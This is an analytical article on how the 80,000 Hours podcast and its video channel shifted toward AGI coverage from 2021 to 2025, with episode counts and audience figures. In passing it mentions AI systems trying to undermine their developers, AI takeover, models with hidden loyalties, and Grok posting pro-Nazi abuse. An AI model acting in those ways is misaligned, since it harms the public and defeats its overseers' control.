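# How the 80,000 Hours Podcast followed its organisation's turn toward AGI, 2021 to 2025

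## What 80,000 Hours wrote about its priorities, 2016 to 2025

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that helps people choose careers in which they can do a lot of good. Since 2016 it has ranked risks from artificial intelligence as the world's most pressing problem. In March 2025 it announced that it would focus its new work on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

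Ben Todd and William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in July 2011, according to its entry on the EA Forum. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find out what helps others most and then do it. In its early years 80,000 Hours strongly emphasised earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. From around 2015 it steered people more towards research, advocacy and policy. 80,000 Hours reported in its review of 2023 to mid-2025 that by 2024 it had the equivalent of about 37 full-time staff and contractors and annual costs of $10.4 million. It runs a website, one-to-one advising, a job board, a service that finds candidates for employers, a podcast and, since 2025, a video programme.

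The podcast began in June 2017, according to the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours Podcast* entry. Rob Wiblin has been its main host throughout. Keiran Harris joined as producer about 14 episodes in, and Luisa Rodriguez later became a second host. About four years into the show, Wiblin described its origin in a conversation that 80,000 Hours published on a second feed, 80k After Hours. He had been interviewing experts on particular global problems so that he could write articles about them, but he found the writing laborious and began releasing the recordings instead. The interviews often last three hours or more and tend to end with what a listener could do about the problem.

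### How a problem gets its rank

Much of the website consists of problem profiles, articles that each assess one global problem and how a person might work on it. The profiles feed a public ranking. According to 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024), the ranking is about what someone should do "on the margin", given how the rest of society already spends its resources. So a huge problem that already receives a lot of money can rank below one that few people have noticed. On its ranking page, 80,000 Hours gives the example of preventing engineered pandemics, on which the world spends $1–2 billion a year, about a five-hundredth of what it spends on climate change.

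The staff compare problems on scale, solvability and neglectedness. In a rewrite of the method, 80,000 Hours defined solvability as the percentage of a problem that would go away if the resources devoted to it doubled. Where progress is easy that might be anything from 10% to 100%, and where it is slow perhaps 1%. Neglectedness covers only the resources that people spend with the intention of solving the problem, because help that arrives by accident proved impractical to measure. Scale is the good that a solution would do. The three then multiply into the quantity that someone choosing a career wants to know:

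good done per extra unit of work = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra unit of work)

80,000 Hours calculates its ranking by applying simple arithmetic to guesses. On the ranking page, the staff write that they are "pretty sure" the order is wrong in at least some ways.

### The ranking from 2016 to 2026

*How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' career guide, describes how the founders' priorities changed. They began in 2009 with global poverty, where they thought a person could have 100 times as much impact as in social work at home. They then turned to factory farming, which affects far more individuals and attracts far less money, and later to future generations, who can't vote or buy anything. If future people count, a catastrophe that ends civilisation is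 much worse than one that kills 99% of humanity and leaves the survivors to recover. Because of this argument, the founders put existential risks (those that could permanently destroy humanity's potential) first, and by 2016 they ranked AI highest among them.

80,000 Hours' 2016 list scored ten areas on a scale where two points stood for a factor of ten. According to EA Concepts, an online glossary of effective altruism's ideas, 80,000 Hours already judged AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, which came last, a difference of more than six points. Only two other areas were in the top category, "recommended", with AI risk: promoting effective altruism, and research into which problems deserve priority.

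In 2022 the organisation published its longest profile yet, on the possibility of an AI-related catastrophe. Its main author, Benjamin Hilton, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within the next 100 years at around 10%, but noted that some experts put it as low as 0.5% and others much higher than 50%. The neglect of the problem was an equally important part of the case for working on it. Hilton estimated that around 300 people in the world worked directly on the problem, with a 90% confidence interval from about 100 to 1,500, and that about $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks in 2020, compared with billions on making AI more capable. He rated the problem's solvability as only moderate, and as highly uncertain.

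The next large revision came three months after the new strategy, in 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), dated 26 June. It explained that the older AI profile had mostly concerned systems whose goals conflict with human interests, and that other dangers had since become apparent. The staff therefore added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list. They worried that a small group, a company or a government could use advanced AI to take control and keep it, perhaps through systems with "secret loyalties" to whoever trained them. 80,000 Hours suggested that, because so few people worked on power grabs, the subject might deserve new people more than AI takeover does. It also gave more space to speculative issues such as the moral status of digital minds and "gradual disempowerment", in which people hand over control to AI bit by bit.

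Two other changes shortened the list. 80,000 Hours folded nuclear weapons into great power conflict, since nuclear war is a major part of the worst scenarios for such a conflict. It also removed the "meta" problems of building effective altruism, improving institutional decision making, and global priorities research, but kept the articles about them online. It said it removed them for clarity, because it is hard to rank a way of solving problems against the problems themselves. I see no reason to doubt this explanation.

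The three areas in the top category in 2016 were AI, priorities research and building effective altruism. AI now has several entries.

By 2026 the list had nine entries. Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026), a reprint from 22 January, lists them in this order: power-seeking AI systems, extreme power concentration, engineered pandemics, emerging challenges, great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health, and climate change. The official page had the same order in March. 80,000 Hours ranks factory farming above global health because there are so many more farmed animals and so little money goes to helping them, though it still regards global health as far more pressing than what most people work on.

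By the organisation's own account, much of this order depends on AI. Its staff name four assumptions behind the list: that AGI could come soon and change a great deal, that catastrophic risks deserve special weight, that all future generations matter, and that it makes sense to work on problems where success is very uncertain. They write that if all four were dropped, factory farming and global health would rise, and that if moral concern for animals were dropped as well, global health might come first. They also warn that their views on problems unrelated to AI will probably go out of date, since they no longer actively investigate those problems.

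### A podcast that didn't follow the ranking

80,000 Hours tries to divide its effort roughly in line with the ranking, but for years the podcast was a deliberate exception. In the conversation on 80k After Hours, Wiblin said people might suspect the show of covering AI far too much, but that the episode list might surprise them. He thought that, if anything, the show had covered pandemics too much.

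Wiblin argued that covering varied topics draws in listeners with varied interests, who then come across problems they had never considered, and that a show about only the handful of top causes would become repetitive. Harris argued that interviews on subjects like criminal justice reform or social media teach listeners a way of thinking that carries over to other problems, and that it is less clear the lessons of an AI episode do. Another reason for the breadth was that the team could be wrong about its top causes. The compromise was to aim somewhere between the team's own priorities and those of the EA community as a whole.

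Harris also said that they planned each quarter's topics carefully, so they were unlikely to discover that 80% of the past year's episodes had been on AI. "Hopefully we can avoid mistakes like that," he said. The remark was offhand and the number surely arbitrary, but in 2025 the plan became to devote 80% of episodes to AI.

### The March 2025 announcement

Niel Bowerman, who had been chief executive since January 2024, set out the new strategy on the EA Forum on 20 March 2025 in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025). He posted it jointly with the organisation's account. From then on, the organisation would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI.

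80,000 Hours (2025) thought it plausible, though "far from guaranteed", that AI companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Laws and norms for the technology are not yet in place, so people can still influence them for a time, and an organisation that moves people into new careers is well placed to help them do so. If this is right, most of the very best careers for doing good now involve AGI, and an adviser who is impartial between causes should concentrate there. The last step is the contestable one, because someone could accept the timeline and still prefer an organisation that covers many causes. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that disagreement in its announcement and called the decision a bet.

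In the discussion under the post, where 80,000 Hours staff answered questions, Bowerman said that internally they mainly use a definition of AGI from researchers at Google DeepMind. It describes a system that performs as well as at least half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

For 2025 the organisation set itself four goals:

- to develop deeper views about the biggest risks of advanced AI and how to reduce them
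- to communicate why and how people can help
- to connect its users with jobs and other openings in the field
- to foster an internal culture that supports the rest, with faster work, more automation and more capacity to produce content

The podcast came under the second goal. It and the video programme were meant to help people understand the key debates about AI and to dispel misconceptions.

In the passage most important to followers of the show, 80,000 Hours wrote that it would be "hugely raising" its bar for new content that isn't relevant to making the transition to AGI go well. Staff would choose topics by asking "How much does this work help make AI go better?" rather than how closely the work relates to AI. An interview about pandemic defences could pass this test with hardly any mention of AI, if AI makes biological weapons easier to build, while one about the latest chatbot might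 fail.

The rule was also firmer for articles than for podcast episodes. The staff wrote that readers could safely assume no new articles on unrelated topics would appear for the foreseeable future, but they made no such statement about episodes. They left some judgement calls open, including which podcast guests might bring in a large enough audience to justify an invitation.

80,000 Hours planned to keep quite a lot of its existing work. Old articles and episodes would remain available, though those on other topics might get less prominence. The job board would still list roles outside AI, but with a higher bar for including them. The career guide, which covers many causes, would still come out as a book, partly because the text was nearly ready and a publisher had signed up. Research into careers in other cause areas, such as global health or animal welfare, more or less stopped, and the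 announcement referred readers interested in those areas to other groups, including Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

80,000 Hours was vague about what might reverse the decision, and the announcement gave no figure or date that would trigger a return to the older approach. It set itself a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course and planned to identify signs that the strategy was failing, such as new information about the likely path of AI or about its own ability to have an impact. It would revisit its goals after 2025.

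The staff wrote that, seen from far enough away, this wasn't that big a change, since they still helped people to have an impact through their careers and still ranked AI first. But they wanted it to cause "real change", and said how much would depend on the programme. Advising, for example, had already favoured people interested in AI risk, "whereas the podcast has been covering a variety of topics". So by the organisation's own account, the podcast had further to move than advising did.

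### From "by 2030" to "within the next decade"

The website has its own version of the announcement, with a different timeline. The forum post describes AGI by 2030 as plausible. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) now has it arriving "within the next decade".

In a December 2025 copy of the web page, 80,000 Hours still wrote "by 2030", and according to a footnote on the current page, it kept that wording through January 2026. The staff still consider AGI by 2030 plausible, but they now think it more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and they give neither period a probability above 50%. The ranking page changed in the same way between January and March 2026.

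The rest of the strategy, including the goals and the test for new content, did not change. That seems defensible, since the case for preparing remains even with a few more years. It also suggests that the strategy never depended on the exact date, even though the date was the first reason the organisation gave for it.

### The podcast team's plan

On 21 March 2025, the day after 80,000 Hours announced its new strategy, Rodriguez told a worried listener on the forum that the podcast team tentatively expected about 80% of its releases over the next two years to focus on AI. She wrote that only around 12 of the 38 main-feed episodes in 2024 had done so, which didn't match the urgency the team felt. The podcast would still cover other subjects, but less often. Bowerman repeated the 80% figure on 4 April in a summary of what each programme would do.

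A fuller plan followed on 10 November 2025, when Michelle Hutchinson, the podcast's new director, published *Changes to the 80k podcast* on the EA Forum. She wrote that the team was reorganising in order to grow (Hutchinson, 2025). She had led the one-to-one advising team and was now in charge of the podcast's strategy. Before her appointment, Wiblin had hosted the podcast, managed the team and set its direction, alongside other projects such as finding a new board for the organisation. The change would let him concentrate on hosting.

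Hutchinson wanted more episodes and a larger team. The team hoped to add a third host in the new year and was recruiting staff to find topics and guests, draft questions, edit, and write titles. It also planned to try voice essays by Wiblin and possibly debates. In its review earlier in 2025, the organisation had raised the possibility of a larger expansion, with up to three episodes a week, more rapid responses to news, and more famous guests.

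She based her case for expansion partly on the podcast's record. In a 2023 survey by the funder Open Philanthropy, 45% of people who said 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced them named the podcast as an important part of that influence. This is decent evidence that the show changed people's careers, but it comes from the years of broad coverage, so we can't infer from it whether a show mostly about AI would do the same.

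The other part was timing, and the intended audience changed with it. Hutchinson wrote that more and more "societal decision makers" have to make choices about AI without a background in the technology, and that a team that had studied the subject for a decade could inform them. The discussions were meant to help people make good decisions in their current jobs, as well as choose where to work. University students had become less of a focus because, as Hutchinson explained in a reply, they take longer to get from hearing an episode to working on the problem. Both choices make sense if transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, a term the organisation often uses interchangeably with AGI) may be only a few years away.

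Hutchinson kept the figure from the spring of around 80% of episodes on AI "for the foreseeable future". This was a plan, and the episode list is the place to check what the team broadcast. The share of AI episodes before the change is also a little uncertain. Rodriguez's count for 2024 comes to just under a third, while Bowerman put the share over the previous two years at about 40%. Both may be right, since they cover different periods, but neither explained what counted as an episode focused on AI.

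## What the episode list shows

About three in ten of the show's new interviews in 2024 were about AI, compared with almost nine in ten in 2025. These shares come from classifying each episode under a fixed rule.

An episode is a new interview if it features a guest and the conversation hasn't appeared on the main feed before. Re-releases, compilations, narrated articles, cross-posts from other shows and chats between the hosts don't count, and a conversation released in two parts counts as two interviews. An interview is about AI if AI or its consequences are the main subject of its title and description.

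| Year | New interviews | Clearly about AI | Adding borderline cases | 80,000 Hours' own total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 30 | 2 (7%) | 5 (17%) | 29 |
| 2022 | list incomplete | – | – | 33 |
| 2023 | list incomplete | – | – | 31 |
| 2024 | 36 | 10 (28%) | 13 (36%) | 45 |
| 2025 | 26 | 23 (88%) | 24 (92%) | – |

The lists for 2022 and 2023 are incomplete, so the table omits the share for both years. The last column comes from the review that 80,000 Hours published in 2025.

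The borderline cases matter most in the early years, when there were few clear ones. There were three in 2021. Nina Schick's interview was about disinformation and synthetic media. The second of two interviews with the AI researcher Chris Olah, from August, mentions AI labs in its title, but according to 80,000 Hours' episode notes it was mostly about his unusual career, how to write a good cold email, and why academics have so little incentive to explain things well. Holden Karnofsky's interview, also from August, was about "the most important century", an argument that combines the history of economic growth, mind uploading and forecasts of transformative AI.

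The doubtful cases for 2024 were Ken Goldberg on why household robots are taking so long, Ezra Karger on forecasts of existential risk, and Jonathan Birch on which beings, including animals and AI systems, might be sentient. Counting only Goldberg of these three gives 11 of 36. For 2025 the doubtful case was Andrew Snyder-Beattie on defending against engineered diseases, which AI may make easier to create. Leaving out Kyle Fish's 2025 interview on the welfare of AI models, on the grounds that digital minds are a separate problem, would give 22 of 26, or 85%.

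The most generous count for 2024 gives 36%, and the strictest for 2025 gives 85%. I can't think of a reasonable way to sort these episodes that would close the gap.

Rodriguez's figure for 2024, around 12 of 38, fits this range. Bowerman's 40% is higher, probably in part because it covers the two years before his post in April 2025. That period includes the start of 2025, when every interview was about AI, and leaves out the first months of 2023, when only one in five was.

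### Why 80,000 Hours counted 45 interviews

The official total for 2024 is nine higher than the count here and seven higher than Rodriguez's. 80,000 Hours didn't explain what it included, but it probably counted some re-releases or compilations. The same explanation fits the figures for 2022. Episode 119 came out on 20 December 2021 and episode 145 on 11 February 2023, so there were at most about 25 numbered episodes in 2022, yet the official total is 33. The show re-released three old episodes in January 2022 alone. But the official total for 2021 is one lower than the count here, even though that year had re-releases too, so the organisation may not have used the same method every year.

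A looser definition that counts releases of every kind gives 36 for 2021 and lowers that year's AI share slightly, to between 6% and 14%. The 2024 share would be 22% if none of the nine extra items was about AI and 42% if all of them were. Even the higher figure is less than half the share for 2025.

### The mixed years

Wiblin rightly said in 2021 that the episode list might surprise people who suspected the show of covering AI too much. Only two of that year's 30 interviews were clearly about AI, although it had been at the top of the organisation's ranking for five years. Brian Christian discussed the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend, and Olah, in his first interview, discussed what happens inside neural networks. Two other interviews, with Lewis Bollard and Leah Garcés, were about factory farming. Wiblin also suspected that the show had done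 too much on pandemics, which looks fair, since at least five interviews that year dealt with COVID-19, disease detection or biological weapons.

The rest ranged widely. Varsha Venugopal described a charity in India that gets children vaccinated by texting reminders to parents and by recruiting the best-connected village gossips. According to 80,000 Hours, the texts usually raise vaccination rates by 8–18%. David Denkenberger explained how to feed everyone if a nuclear winter blocked out the sun, partly by having paper mills turn wood into sugar for about a dollar per person per day. Mushtaq Khan discussed corruption and industrial policy, Cal Newport discussed email, and the philosopher David Wallace defended the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics.

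AI came up in some of these conversations. Two of Wiblin's dozen unusual questions for the politician Andrew Yang were about AI. One was whether people who fear it are crazy or a valuable insurance policy, and the other was how people will live fulfilling lives if they no longer need to work. Counting only each episode's main subject therefore understates how much a regular listener heard about AI in 2021.

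The staff seem to have liked the breadth. When 80,000 Hours (2022) asked them to recommend their favourite releases of the previous year, most thought first of Harris's interview with Howie Lempel, the organisation's chief of staff, about working through depression and anxiety. The twelve picks also included both of Olah's interviews, Khan's, and one with Max Roser on collecting COVID-19 data.

### After ChatGPT

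The show didn't turn to AI straight away after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its first interviews of 2023 included Athena Aktipis on cancer and Christopher Brown on why the abolition of slavery wasn't inevitable. Robert Long, a philosopher whom a leading AI company had commissioned to study whether large language models are conscious, appeared in March. The timing was partly due to news that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had been telling users it was sentient. According to the episode notes, Long put the chance that such models were conscious at well under 1%, but thought people should prepare for AI systems that seem conscious.

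More AI interviews followed that year. Karnofsky returned to explain how AIs might take over even if they were no smarter than humans. Jan Leike talked about OpenAI's alignment work, Mustafa Suleyman about containing the technology he had helped develop, and Lennart Heim about governing AI through the computer chips it needs. These guests built AI systems or were trying to regulate them, whereas much of the 2021 material had been about how to think about the future in general.

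The podcast still covered many other subjects. In 2024 Carl Shulman gave a two-part interview on the economy and government after AGI, Sella Nevo discussed who might steal AI models, and Nathan Calvin explained a Californian bill to regulate the largest ones. But around 25 new interviews that year, or one every two weeks, were not about AI. They included Annie Jacobsen on nuclear war, Venki Ramakrishnan on ageing and Sébastien Moro on the abilities of fish.

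### The change came before the announcement

The show ended 2024 with Cameron Meyer Shorb on the suffering of wild animals and Sam Bowman on housing. All four new interviews released between then and 20 March 2025, when 80,000 Hours announced its strategy, were about AI. Allan Dafoe discussed how far anyone can steer a technology, and William MacAskill argued that AI could cause a century of progress in a decade. In the other two, both "emergency pods" made at short notice in response to news, nonprofit law expert Rose Chan Loui explained the fight over OpenAI's plan to restructure.

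Four episodes is a small sample, but if the team had still been choosing AI for about 30% of its interviews, the chance of four in a row would have been under 1%. The two emergency pods had the same guest and followed the same story, and counting them as one choice raises the chance to about 3%. Interviews also take weeks to arrange and edit, so the team must have chosen at least some of these subjects early in the year or before. The podcast was probably already following the new strategy while the organisation was still working out how to announce it.

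The run continued, and 19 of the 22 interviews released after the announcement were about AI. That share, 86%, is a little above the 80% that the team had said to expect. Buck Shlegeris explained AI control, which means finding ways to get useful work out of an AI system safely even if it is trying to undermine its developers. Tom Davidson described how a tiny group could use AI to seize a country. Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, described experiments on what its models seem to prefer. Toby Ord explained why the graphs AI companies use to show progress are less encouraging than they appear. In October Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, listed 39 projects that he hoped people would take on.

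The three exceptions were Snyder-Beattie, Ian Dunt on why British governments struggle to get anything done, and Hugh White on the end of US hegemony. None of their subjects is especially far from the new strategy. Snyder-Beattie's is near the top of the organisation's ranking, and the quality of government and relations between great powers both affect what happens with AI.

### What the AI episodes replaced

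In 2025 the podcast increased its share of AI interviews both by adding more of them and by cutting interviews on other subjects. The number about AI rose from 10 or 11 to 23, while the number on everything else fell from about 25 to three. Total output fell by ten interviews.

Global health and animal welfare had been regular subjects, but in 2025 no new interview was mainly about either. Both remained on the organisation's list of pressing problems. In 2024, Dean Spears had discussed newborn babies in Uttar Pradesh, Rachel Glennerster had discussed incentives for developing vaccines, and Sarah Eustis-Guthrie had explained why she closed her charity. Animals had even more time that year, with Bollard on factory farming, Bob Fischer on comparing the welfare of different species, and Meghan Barrett on insects, as well as Moro and Shorb.

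80,000 Hours returned to global health in spring 2026 with a compilation of about four hours, introduced by Rodriguez. It replayed advice from 17 past guests on topics including lead poisoning, malaria and village influencers. The compilation may be more useful to newcomers than any single interview, but it contains no new reporting on a field where prices, funding and evidence keep changing.

Rodriguez had done many of the interviews on these subjects, including those with Spears, Eustis-Guthrie, Barrett and Moro, while Wiblin had interviewed Shulman and hosted the emergency pods. This was only a tendency, as Rodriguez also interviewed Long, Nevo and Calvin about AI, and Wiblin interviewed Bowman about housing. By November 2026 the tendency had gone. That month Rodriguez made video essays about China's access to AI chips and about how far Anthropic's AI was speeding up its own development,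 and Wiblin made one about what Congress could do.

### The show's own keywords

80,000 Hours labels its episodes by subject, so the count can be checked without anyone outside the organisation deciding which episodes are about AI. Justin Dollman used these labels in *AI Talk as a Fraction of Podcast Discourse* (2025), published about six weeks after the announcement. He collected the whole history of four podcasts: The 80,000 Hours Podcast, All-In, The Ezra Klein Show and Hard Fork. He picked shows that pay attention to AI without being devoted to it, so that a rise in coverage might indicate that AI was becoming more important to society. For 80,000 Hours, he found that the share of episodes with an AI keyword was rising over time.

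Not every show Dollman looked at had moved so far. He was surprised by how few episodes of The Ezra Klein Show were about AI, given how seriously its host takes the subject, and ended up plotting the raw number instead of a percentage. The contrast supports only limited conclusions because he measured each show differently. He classified a large sample of text from each episode of Klein's show, but used the time stamps for All-In.

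The analysis was the final project for a course on AI governance, and Dollman called it "more of a promissory note than an actual submission". He showed the result for 80,000 Hours in a chart and gave no figures in the text. He also hadn't yet separated episodes about AI safety from those about other AI topics, such as jobs or how models work. Most of 2025 was still to come when he wrote it, so his finding mainly concerns the slower rise in earlier years. Still, it supports the view that the show was moving towards AI well before the new strategy.

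Comparing two copies of the archive extends the same method. 80,000 Hours had given the AI keyword to 49 episodes by May 2024 and to 74 of the archive's 243 episodes (30%) by September 2025. Over the same 16 months, the keyword for catastrophic pandemics gained two episodes, nuclear war gained three, and building effective altruism gained none.

Some of that rise may come from relabelling. The number of episodes under "world problems" rose by 79, from 134 to 213. The show released far fewer episodes than that in the same period, so staff must have added keywords to old ones. Factory farming (17 episodes) and global health (21) had no keyword of their own in the earlier copy. An episode can also have several keywords, and one that only touches on AI may get the same AI keyword as one entirely about it. The keywords are therefore better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

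### 2026, and a new description

The list for 2026 has too many gaps to give a yearly figure, but two stretches are unbroken. From March to May, eight of ten consecutive releases were about AI. Only four of the ten were new interviews, three of them on AI: Yoshua Bengio on designing an honest AI, MacAskill on what character AI systems should have, and Richard Moulange on AI and biological weapons. The fourth was about the risks of a ceasefire in Ukraine. Most of the other six releases were essays by Wiblin, on subjects such as a new Anthropic model and a misleading statistic about company AI projects.

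All eight releases from 5 November to late in the month were about AI. Only one was a new interview, with the historian Julian Gewirtz on how Beijing sees AI risk. The others were three essays by the hosts, a set of lectures by Paul Christiano, a re-release of Karnofsky's interview, a cross-post from another podcast, and an introduction to a collection of the show's best AI episodes. At least one episode between the two stretches was on another subject. In July, Spencer Greenberg talked about staying sane while trying to save the world.

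Interviews have become a worse measure of the show because its format has changed. In 2021 they made up 30 of the feed's 36 releases, so counting them covered most of the show. A count of new interviews for November 2026 would include only one episode.

The two hosts who joined in 2026 also came from work on AI. Zershaaneh Qureshi had spent a year researching when AGI might arrive. She introduced herself on the EA Forum after about six months of occasional appearances on the podcast. Tom Reed had tested advanced models at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to 80,000 Hours.

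80,000 Hours took more than a year to bring the show's description into line with its content. For years the feed had described the show as conversations about "the world's most pressing problems". By September 2025 the top of the show's web page was about AI, but the older wording remained further down. By late November the whole page was about AI, and it mentioned pandemics only as something that AI might help to cause. The feed still had the old description in late February 2026, but by mid-April it had changed to "the most important conversations about artificial intelligence you won't hear anywhere else". At least one podcast app still displayed the old text in May, probably because it hadn't updated its copy.

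## Audience figures and the AI in Context video channel

The podcast's audience grew every year from 2021 to 2025, including the years when most of its interviews were unrelated to AI. In its September 2025 review, 80,000 Hours estimated that people spent 195,902 hours with the show in 2021 and 374,880 in 2024. By June 2025, people were spending time with it at a rate of 560,000 hours a year.

| Year | Engagement hours | Change on the year before | Subscribers |
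|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 195,902 | +52% | 41,190 |
| 2022 | 275,194 | +40% | 60,738 |
| 2023 | 306,205 | +11% | 78,445 |
| 2024 | 374,880 | +22% | 99,416 |
| 2025 | 560,000 (annualised, June) | +49% | about 127,000 (November) |

The last subscriber figure comes from Hutchinson and covers Spotify, YouTube and Apple Podcasts. It is 28% above the 2024 total, which was 27% above the 2023 total. So subscribers grew at about the same rate as before the show concentrated on AI, while hours rose much faster. The average subscriber doesn't hear much of the show. Hours per subscriber fell from 4.8 in 2021 to 3.8 in 2024, and a single interview often lasts three hours.

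### The move to video

Besides the subject matter, the move to video is an obvious explanation for the jump in hours. In late 2024 the podcast team adopted what 80,000 Hours calls a "video-first strategy", filming its interviews for YouTube as well as releasing the audio. YouTube accounted for about 75,000 hours of engagement in 2024, which was 20% of the show's total and more than the whole increase over 2023. The organisation says listening on platforms such as Spotify and Apple Podcasts stayed mostly flat. By June 2025 YouTube's share was 64%.

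The team started filming only a few months before the run of AI interviews that began in January 2025, so the two changes overlap almost completely. Separating their effects would require comparing AI interviews with filmed interviews on other subjects from the same months, but the show released only three of those after the March announcement. Public interest in AI was also growing, and YouTube recommends videos to people who have never heard of the channel.

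The audio feed offers a rough test of how the turn to AI affected the audience, because its listeners got the new subjects without a new format. According to 80,000 Hours, engagement in March 2025 beat the previous monthly record by 43%, and June beat the record again by 59%. If the second percentage is relative to March, June's total was about 2.3 times the old record. YouTube's 64% share would exceed the old record by itself, and the remaining 36% comes to about 0.8 of the old record, which is roughly what audio would have contributed to a record month in 2024. On this estimate, the turn to AI neither attracted many extra audio listeners nor drove many away, although gains and losses could have cancelled out.

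80,000 Hours was cautious about the growth on YouTube. It thought viewers there might be less engaged than the audience elsewhere, which would make an extra hour watched on YouTube worth less than an extra hour of audio.

### Surveys of influence

Listening hours don't measure whether anyone did anything differently afterwards. The best evidence on that comes from two surveys that predate the change of strategy.

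The first is a 2023 survey by Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by one of the funder's grantmakers, describes the method. The funder approached people who already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including employees of AI labs, staff at policy and research organisations, and promising people early in their careers. It asked them to list, unprompted, the four most important influences on their career path. Of 329 respondents, 66 (20%) named 80,000 Hours. Only university groups were named more often, by 82 respondents.

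The 45% who credited the podcast were a share of only the respondents whom 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced. If that group was just the 66, about 30 people credited the podcast, though other survey questions may have identified more people for the group. The funder chose respondents because they had ended up in the field or were heading there, so the survey can't show what fraction of all listeners changed course. But it was a good way to find out what had influenced the people the funder most wanted to reach, and an unprompted answer is stronger evidence than one chosen from a list.

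For the second, wider survey, *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* invited anyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or engaged with its community "however loosely", and about 2,000 people responded. Respondents could choose any number of factors that had most improved their ability to have a positive impact over the previous 12 months. 80,000 Hours reported that 34% chose at least one of its services, which put it second to personal connections. About 15% of men and 10% of women chose the podcast, and Hutchinson noted that it did about as well as the movement's main conferences.

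Almost a fifth of the respondents had reached the survey through 80,000 Hours, which probably inflates its results. Excluding them lowers the share who said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved in EA from 59% to 53%, but the organisation still ranks first on that question.

We can learn little about the newer show from either survey. Some 2023 respondents may have arrived through an episode on animals or global health and only later taken an interest in AI. The EA Survey was due to close on 31 December 2024, just before the run of AI interviews began. Even asking the same questions again could miss the people the show is now meant to inform, since a government official who watches one interview on YouTube is unlikely to fill in a survey of the EA community.

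### A separate channel for newcomers

In mid-2024, 80,000 Hours decided to start a video programme, several months before it announced its focus on AGI. Chana Messinger became head of video in February 2025, and Aric Floyd, who had worked as an actor, joined as presenter. On 9 July they launched AI in Context, a YouTube channel about the risks of transformative AI. It is separate from the podcast's filmed interviews, which appear on the organisation's main channel.

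The channel's first long video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, dramatises AI 2027, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which rapid AI progress ends in either human extinction or an extreme concentration of power. In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, Messinger and Floyd (2025) explained that they began with a story because people will watch a good one even if they don't know or trust the channel yet, whereas a video arguing that AI might pose an existential risk would depend more on trust. They were aiming for thoughtful people who had followed AI lightly and hadn't decided what to make of it.

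The team expected the video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. It had nearly two million within a week and 8.9 million by late December 2025, according to *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025). Viewers had spent 1.4 million hours on the 34-minute video, more than the podcast's total for 2020 to 2024. The organisation's overall engagement figures for 2025, which had already more than doubled the 2024 total when it published its review, therefore mainly measure AI in Context rather than the podcast.

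The second video, released on 2 October, covered how Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting pro-Nazi abuse and calling itself "MechaHitler". The team used the incident to explain how a company can lose control of its own system and how competition affects safety. By December the video had 2.7 million views and 419,000 watch hours. These figures were less than a third of the first video's, but they made it much less likely that the first video's success was a fluke.

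It is harder to tell how much of this success came from the production and how much from the subject. *Should other EA cause areas try to copy the recent success*, a question on the EA Forum, noted that another channel's AI video had reached eight million views in three weeks. Messinger thought the AI 2027 scenario does well by default, since a BBC version was also an unusual hit, but gave much of the credit to cinematic filming, a strong opening, and a newsletter sent to 500,000 people. *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* describes making dozens of preview images for each video, mostly after launch, and testing them against one another for about six hours at a time.

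Before AI in Context existed, 80,000 Hours had made videos based on its problem profiles. Viewers watched on average 23% of the one on AI and 35% of the one on biosecurity. The two videos had roughly the same format, though their lengths may have differed. Two videos are limited evidence, but they don't suggest that AI holds people's attention better than other subjects do.

By March 2026, the first video had passed 10 million views and the second had passed three million, Messinger and Floyd (2026) reported in *New Video* when they released the third. The third video covers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. The team felt that its earlier videos had not directly addressed the main argument for worrying about loss of control, and wanted to go through it in full. The video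 also presents the views of people who disagree with parts of the book's argument. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025 reported that the video team had doubled to four staff.

Viewers' ratings of the first video were 97% positive, but some critics thought viewers had to take too much of it on trust. A commenter on Messinger's retrospective argued that the scenario depends heavily on its authors' guesses and that the video should have made this clear. The objection seems fair because the video was meant for newcomers, who are the least able to supply the missing caveats. In the third video, the presenter partly answers it by discussing where he and his colleagues disagree with the book.

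### What an hour is worth

The AI 2027 video cost about $50,000 in direct spending and 450 hours of staff time, which Messinger put at about $160,000 in total. Dividing by the watch time gives the cost of an hour:

$160,000 ÷ 1,400,000 hours ≈ $0.11 per hour

For the MechaHitler video she gave $0.39, although her rounded figures of $174,000 and 419,000 hours come out nearer to $0.42. Both are very cheap, but an hour of video may do much less than an hour of reading. Messinger reasoned that people who come across a video are less likely to be in the organisation's target audience and probably pay less attention. On the other hand, they are less likely to have found 80,000 Hours by some other route. She thought reasonable estimates ran from 1/3 to 1/300 of the value of an hour on the website. The cost of the equivalent of one website hour is then:

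- at 1/3: $0.114 × 3 ≈ $0.34
- at 1/300: $0.114 × 300 ≈ $34

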